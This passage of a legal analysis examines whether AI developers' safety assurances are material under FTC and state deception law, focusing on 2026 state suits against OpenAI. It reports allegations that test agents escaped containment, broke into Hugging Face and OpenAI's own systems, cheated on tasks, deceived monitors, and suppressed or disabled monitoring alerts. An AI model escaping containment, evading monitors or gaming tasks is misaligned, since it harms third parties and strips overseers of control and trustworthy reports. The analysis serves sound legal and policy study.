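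The hypothetical claim covers both testing and monitoring, so a regulator would have a stronger case that it matters to business buyers if it focused on the monitoring. The regulator would also have to link the tests to the product being bought, because the claim refers to the developer's "most capable models" and a customer may be buying a smaller or older one.

A developer could respond that companies put their own limits on agents. They decide which files an agent can open, keep logs, and require an employee to approve risky actions. These controls make the developer's testing less important, but companies also have to decide how strict the controls should be. A company that believes the developer has watched a model closely may let it change live records without approval. Had the company known that the developer had not, it might have bought the same model but only let it read those records.

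If a safety claim affected the permissions a company gave an AI agent, that would be enough to make the claim material, because the FTC's definition covers buyers' conduct as well as their choice of product. A regulator could therefore look for changes in permissions as well as lost sales. If companies had restricted their agents soon after learning about unmonitored tests, their system logs might record the change and its date. This evidence would be stronger if they had not restricted other developers' agents at the same time.

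### Contracts and audits

A developer may object that large companies do not choose suppliers based on public statements. They negotiate contracts, inspect audit reports and run their own tests. If a safety promise had mattered to them, they would have written it into the contract.

ECM made much the same argument. It said that its customers were sophisticated purchasers who received full information during a long sales process, and that some tested the additive themselves. Chappell rejected this on the facts and the law. Many customers had no laboratory that could test biodegradation and had consulted no outside expert, and some testified that they had believed the claim. Section 5 also does not require proof that any particular buyer relied on the claim.

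FTC staff said the customers knew about manufacturing plastic but not about biodegradation. Many AI buyers are in a similar position. A bank may be good at assessing credit risk and testing software but have no way of knowing whether a developer's test machines were online in a given month. FTC staff have also said that AI companies must keep their commitments to business customers wherever they make them. That gives little support to the idea that only commitments in the contract count.

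Chappell's answer would not hold for every buyer. FTC staff contrasted ECM's other customers with 3M, which they said had tested the additive, found no biodegradation and declined to buy it. Chappell found that 3M did buy some in February 2010, though this may have been for testing. A company that can check a claim thoroughly has less reason to rely on the seller's word. If a cloud provider had inspected the invented developer's test machines and seen that some were online, the developer's claim would be unlikely to affect its decision.

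The usual security report for a software supplier describes controls over a defined set of systems, typically the ones that serve customers. It may not cover the machines on which a developer tests unreleased models, so a buyer could read the report carefully and still have only the developer's statement about those machines.

A missing contract term is more ambiguous. The buyer may not have cared about the subject, but a small company usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, and a large one may have asked for a promise about testing and settled for a written answer in a questionnaire. Many commercial contracts also include a clause under which the contract replaces all earlier statements. Such a clause could make it harder for the buyer to sue over the questionnaire, but the FTC is not a party to the contract, and the question and answer would still be evidence of what the buyer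 wanted to know.

Negotiation records could show whether a safety claim changed a buyer's conduct. It would have done so if the buyer asked for a right to inspect test logs, then dropped the request after the developer assured it that monitoring was constant. But if the buyer struck out a testing clause to save a week of legal work, its testimony would help the developer argue that the claim was not material.

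## State deception law and the 2026 suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce their own deception statutes, which do not always match Section 5. In 2026, at least ten of them sued OpenAI under those statutes. California's suit is mainly about how the company contains and monitors its models during testing, so it is the closest of the ten to a dispute over catastrophic-risk safety claims. The other nine are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users.

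### What a state has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" is much broader here than in an ordinary fraud case because it covers any practice likely to deceive members of the public, even if the business did not know that what it said was false.

The California Supreme Court explained how materiality fits into this law in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009). Smokers had sued as a class, alleging that cigarette companies lied for decades about the dangers of smoking. During the case, California's voters passed Proposition 64, which lets private plaintiffs sue only if they lost money or property "as a result of" the unfair competition. The court took this to mean that a smoker who leads a class action over false advertising must have relied on the advertising, but that the other class members do not have to prove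 they did.

The court also made reliance fairly easy to prove. A judge can infer it if the false statement was material, and a statement is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it in deciding what to do in the transaction. The statement does not have to be the main reason for the purchase. Smokers who saw a long advertising campaign do not have to identify which advertisements persuaded them.

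California's test is whether buyers would attach importance to a claim, which differs slightly from the FTC's test of whether the claim is likely to affect their choice. Suppose a bank spends an hour discussing a developer's assurance about isolated testing, then picks that developer because its price is half anyone else's. The bank attached importance to the assurance, but would probably have made the same choice without it, so the assurance fits California's wording better than the FTC's. The difference will rarely decide a case, because a claim that many buyers weigh will usually affect some of their choices.

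An attorney general has less to prove than a private plaintiff. Proposition 64's new requirement does not apply to public prosecutors, so the state does not have to show that a customer relied on the statement or lost money. The state can win large penalties without that proof. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), California accused the company of misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial judge counted about 275,000 violations, mostly by estimating how many misleading documents the company had circulated, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or nearly $344 million.

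The appeals court upheld most of that judgment but cut the penalty to about $302 million. It removed the portion based on sales staff's conversations with doctors because the state had too little evidence of what the staff had said. A state could have the same problem if an AI developer's salesperson assured a customer by telephone that the company isolates its tests, but not if the company gave that assurance in a written answer to a security questionnaire.

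The importance of materiality is less clear when the attorney general is the plaintiff. In *Tobacco II* the court used materiality mainly to infer reliance, which the state does not have to prove, so California could argue that a statement likely to deceive is enough. A judge would probably still want some reason to think that the statement mattered, since consumer law is generally not meant to address false statements that consumers ignore. The mesh case offers little guidance, because few people would doubt that patients care about the risks of an implant.

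Private plaintiffs have good reason to avoid arguments that depend on reliance. In November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the danger of the technology rather than false assurances about it. The groups describe the companies as "frank" about the risks and quote warnings from several of their chief executives. They can argue that a practice is dangerous without finding a customer who believed it was safe, but they still have to show that they lost money or property themselves.

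### Florida, New York and Massachusetts

Other states bring the buyer's decision into the test in different ways:

| Law | When a statement is deceptive | How the buyer's decision comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | It is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | The statement must be likely to affect the buyer's choice or conduct |
| California | It is likely to deceive members of the public | A reasonable person would attach importance to it |
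| Florida | It is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | Through the word "detriment", and through the FTC's own test |
| New York | It is misleading in a material way | Through the word "material", which some courts define as the FTC does |
| Massachusetts | It could lead reasonable consumers to act differently | The effect on their decision is the test |

Florida's wording comes from a 2003 decision quoted in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Florida's statute requires judges to give great weight to the FTC's interpretation of Section 5, so a regulator there could probably use the FTC's presumptions. In New York, a private plaintiff must prove injury but not reliance, and the attorney general does not have to prove either.

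Massachusetts has the most demanding wording, which its highest court used in a 2004 case about "light" cigarettes. In 2019 the state's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of misleading consumers about how its products contribute to climate change, and in 2021 a trial judge refused to dismiss the case. Because one driver who changes petrol stations has practically no effect on the climate, the ruling gives some support to the view that a false claim about a shared danger can be deceptive, although it came before either side had presented evidence about what drivers care about.

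### California's allegations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a research environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. According to a CNBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), Bonta claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and that the company is a public nuisance, meaning roughly that it unreasonably endangers the community at large.

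The deception allegations closely resemble the invented claim about "isolated environments under constant monitoring". Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage. He also alleges that it told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and "with constant oversight". According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped, deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, and broke its own internal policies.

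These are Bonta's descriptions of the assurances, and OpenAI's exact words will matter. If OpenAI wrote that its oversight was constant, the state could disprove that express claim by showing a few unmonitored hours. If OpenAI wrote only that it monitors its models closely, the state has to argue that reasonable readers would take this to mean constant oversight.

In a later part of the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. He adds that OpenAI itself reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more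 capable.

In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is hard to say how bad this is without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures would be 0.8% of 10,000 tests but 0.008% of a million. Bonta says OpenAI refused to provide the details needed to evaluate the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

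If the allegation is accurate, even the lower rate could contradict a promise that the test environments were strong enough to prevent escapes, but it would not show that customers cared about the promise. A business that learned of 80 escapes might look for another supplier or decide that a failure rate of 0.008% was acceptable.

### Remedies and OpenAI's reply

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and, as Boone reports, give up any profits from the practices Bonta calls risky. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) also describes the request for changes and financial penalties.

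The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the court has some discretion over how to count violations. If it counted one for each of 1,000 Californian businesses that received a false assurance in a questionnaire, the maximum would be $2.5 million, compared with $2.5 billion if it counted one for each of a million subscribers who saw the assurance on a web page. The state therefore has a financial reason to find out which customers saw OpenAI's statements, even though it does not have to prove that any customer relied on them.

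OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The company said it would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

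The point about other laboratories could be used to argue that the claims were not material, since customers who learned the truth about OpenAI might have had no safer alternative. That argument has some force for a consumer who just wants a chatbot. It is weaker for a business, which could have bought less, demanded a contractual promise or given AI agents fewer permissions. The argument also assumes that customers could not have found a developer that had similar failures but described them honestly.

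### Customers and the public

Bonta alleges that OpenAI's assurances "were misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". The allegation about customers is the important one for materiality, because California's definition concerns a reasonable person's decision in a transaction, and most members of the public whom an escaped agent might harm have no transaction with OpenAI. The danger to the public matters most for the nuisance claim.

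In the complaint's introduction, Bonta emphasizes these bystanders more than customers, writing that governments, businesses and others who depend on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. The first sentence of the California Attorney General's press release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), likewise accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" and does not mention customers.

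Bonta does not say in the introduction that any customer would have chosen a different model, paid less or used ChatGPT differently if OpenAI had told the truth. He stresses that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced than the models currently on the market". This makes the experiments sound more dangerous, but it also separates them from the product.

Bonta says that OpenAI's experimental agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. If those systems held customers' files or ran the service they paid for, poor containment threatened the customers directly. A bank might well change suppliers to protect its own records, even if it would not do so to protect Hugging Face. The state would need to show which systems the agents reached and what they could have done there.

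California could look for better evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. The company normally holds the most useful records, such as security questionnaires, web logs and cancellation forms. This may be why a state would sue before it had proof of what customers wanted.

The date of purchase also matters. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21. Someone who subscribed in June might have believed that the test environments could contain the models, but someone who followed the news and subscribed in August had good reason to doubt it. The state's evidence on materiality should therefore focus on customers who bought before the disclosure, or on new assurances that OpenAI gave afterwards.

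### How California could win without proving that buyers cared

California's nuisance claim requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. It does not depend on a buyer's decision, and harm to bystanders counts as much as harm to subscribers. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Many of the children at risk lived in homes that someone else had painted decades earlier, so the case did not depend on what their families had believed when making a purchase.

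OpenAI would argue that running experiments on its own machines is very different from selling paint. The state would reply that the experiments did not stay on those machines. Either way, the dispute would be about danger and control.

The state could also use the other parts of the Unfair Competition Law. It could argue that testing dangerous models without adequate containment is unfair, whatever OpenAI said about it. It could also argue that the practice was unlawful because OpenAI broke another law, such as SB 53.

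California might therefore win without a ruling on whether safety claims are material to buyers. The judge could order OpenAI to improve its test environments because they endanger the public, without deciding whether safety claims led anyone to buy ChatGPT. Other developers would need a ruling on the deception claim itself to learn what a court thinks about materiality.

### OpenAI's likely defences to the deception claim

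OpenAI may argue that it wrote its assurances to inform officials and researchers, not to sell anything. Whether this argument succeeds depends on where each statement appeared and who repeated it. OpenAI may also argue that words such as "secure" are puffery, which is more plausible for a slogan than for a description of monitoring.

OpenAI could also argue that it had already warned the public, so no reasonable customer thought its experiments were free of danger. Bonta concedes that the company has spoken about the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and the non-profit groups quote Sam Altman calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. But a general warning does not correct a specific promise. If a swimming pool's owner warns visitors that swimming is dangerous but promises that a lifeguard is always on duty, they still won't know that the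 lifeguard leaves at noon.

OpenAI could also deny that it said anything false. A secure environment can fail, and the company might show that it sincerely described its precautions. Sincerity would not be a complete defence, because California does not have to prove that OpenAI knew a statement was false. The state also alleges that there were warning signs. If OpenAI kept promising secure testing after it had evidence of escapes, it would have trouble presenting the July attack as unforeseeable.

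OpenAI would probably argue that its safety assurances were not material because people choose a model for its answers, price and speed. Its case would be stronger if few customers had opened the pages with those assurances. In 2010 a California appeals court refused to let a class action include everyone in the state who had bought Listerine over a six-month period, partly because many bottles had not carried the disputed claim. That ruling concerned private plaintiffs seeking money, so it would not bar a suit by the state, but its reasoning about whether buyers saw the claim would still help OpenAI.

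### Florida's suit

Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls the case the first of its kind by a state. The suit names Altman personally and five OpenAI companies. Four of its ten counts use Florida's deception statute, and the rest include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance.

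Florida alleges that ChatGPT gave users dangerous medical advice, encouraged some people to harm themselves, helped others to plan violence and made teenagers dependent on it. The state says OpenAI deceived consumers by calling ChatGPT safe, exaggerating its ability to carry out complex tasks, giving it human characteristics, and claiming adequate safety testing while undermining that testing for profit. It also accuses the company of failing to warn users.

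Florida addresses materiality most directly in its fraud count, where it alleges that ChatGPT's safety is "material" to Floridians' decisions about whether to subscribe to or use the product. It also alleges that OpenAI used safety claims in its marketing to attract users, and that consumers relied on those claims. The state does not name a customer or cite a survey in those paragraphs of the complaint. It does point to specific marketing, including OpenAI's statement on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default".

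Few judges would need a survey to believe that parents care about that statement. Parents often decide whether their child may use the product, and the danger is to that child. Suppose a parent believes that an unsafe chatbot adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of their child's death, and values the child's life at $10 million. Avoiding that risk is worth $10 a year to them. That is about 800,000 times the stake of the purely selfish customer in the earlier calculation, deciding whether to leave a developer that might cause a catastrophe. Florida's claim also fits the FTC's presumption for health and safety, because the alleged danger comes from using the product.

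The allegation about safety testing is closer to catastrophic risk. Florida says OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and so spent one week on an evaluation that needed months. It also says the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". But OpenAI was about to sell the model it was testing, and Florida alleges that several people who died or suffered serious harm had used that model. A customer could therefore have a private reason to care how long the tests lasted. California's allegations about containment lack that direct link to the finished product.

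Florida's complaint also cites a more typical catastrophic-risk claim. It alleges that Altman promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI, and that the team received 1% or 2%. The promise was specific enough for an auditor to check, but Florida describes it in a section about Altman's character and does not include it in the list of deceptive statements to consumers. The state may have thought it hard to argue that someone subscribed to ChatGPT because of that team's share of computing power.

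OpenAI's best defences to this suit probably do not concern materiality. It can point to the parental controls that Florida acknowledges the company introduced in September 2025, and dispute that ChatGPT caused particular deaths. It might also argue that federal law or the First Amendment protects some of the chatbot's output. It could call its statement that safety is "core to our mission" puffery, but that would work less well for the promise about teenagers. It could also argue that free users have bought nothing, though Florida has anticipated this by alleging that users provide valuable data in exchange for the service.

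### The eight states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) calls the suits a coordinated, bipartisan effort, though *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

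These states also focus on harm to users. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and use it more. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of "lying to Iowans" by claiming that ChatGPT is safe. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* similarly presents the case as being about ChatGPT's safety.

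OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It said no system can be perfect and states should make policies for the whole industry. OpenAI was answering the allegation that its product is unsafe, and it did not suggest that parents don't care about safety. By advertising its protections for teenagers, it has in effect conceded that some customers want them.

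Courts may not apply the same test in all eight cases. Arizona's statute covers deception whether or not it misled anyone, and uses the word "material" for facts that a seller conceals. Kansas bans deliberate falsehoods about a material fact. These differences probably matter little for a claim that a chatbot is safe for children, which would be material under almost any definition. They could matter much more if a state later added a claim about containment.

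Xinhua reports that some of the states are also asking courts to address catastrophic risk by limiting the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI could object that these limits have little to do with a false promise to parents. Courts generally expect an order to address the conduct that broke the law, and a chatbot can give a teenager dangerous advice without being able to improve itself. The states would probably need either another legal claim or evidence that the same weakness in OpenAI's safety work caused both problems.

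The table compares how the suits connect OpenAI's statements to a buyer's decision.

| | Florida | The eight states | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger alleged | Harm to users, especially children, and to victims of users' violence | Harm to users, especially children, and to other people | Cyberattacks by models under test |
| Main assurance at issue | ChatGPT is safe, reliable and properly tested | ChatGPT is safe | OpenAI monitors its models and tests them in secure environments |
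| Link to a buyer's decision | Florida alleges that safety affects whether people subscribe, and that they relied on OpenAI's claims | The states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about the product's safety | Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers as well as the public |
| Who has a private reason to care | Users and parents | Users and parents | Mainly customers whose own data or systems were at risk |

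### The stage the suits have reached

None of these allegations has been proven. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on materiality in any of the state suits. California's suit is less than three weeks old, and a defendant there normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. OpenAI will probably first ask the judge to dismiss some of the claims.

At that point the judge has to assume that the state's factual allegations are true. Materiality is usually a question of fact, so OpenAI would have to show that isolated testing is obviously unimportant to any reasonable customer, and it seems unlikely to succeed. But an early ruling for California would only let the state try to prove its case. If the deception claim reaches trial, a judge will decide it, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the government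 seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. Florida has asked for a jury, which may well include parents and people who pay for chatbots.

The cases may also settle before any court decides whether OpenAI's customers cared about the monitoring. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the October suits followed Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. A similar agreement could make OpenAI change its products or its tests and pay a great deal of money.
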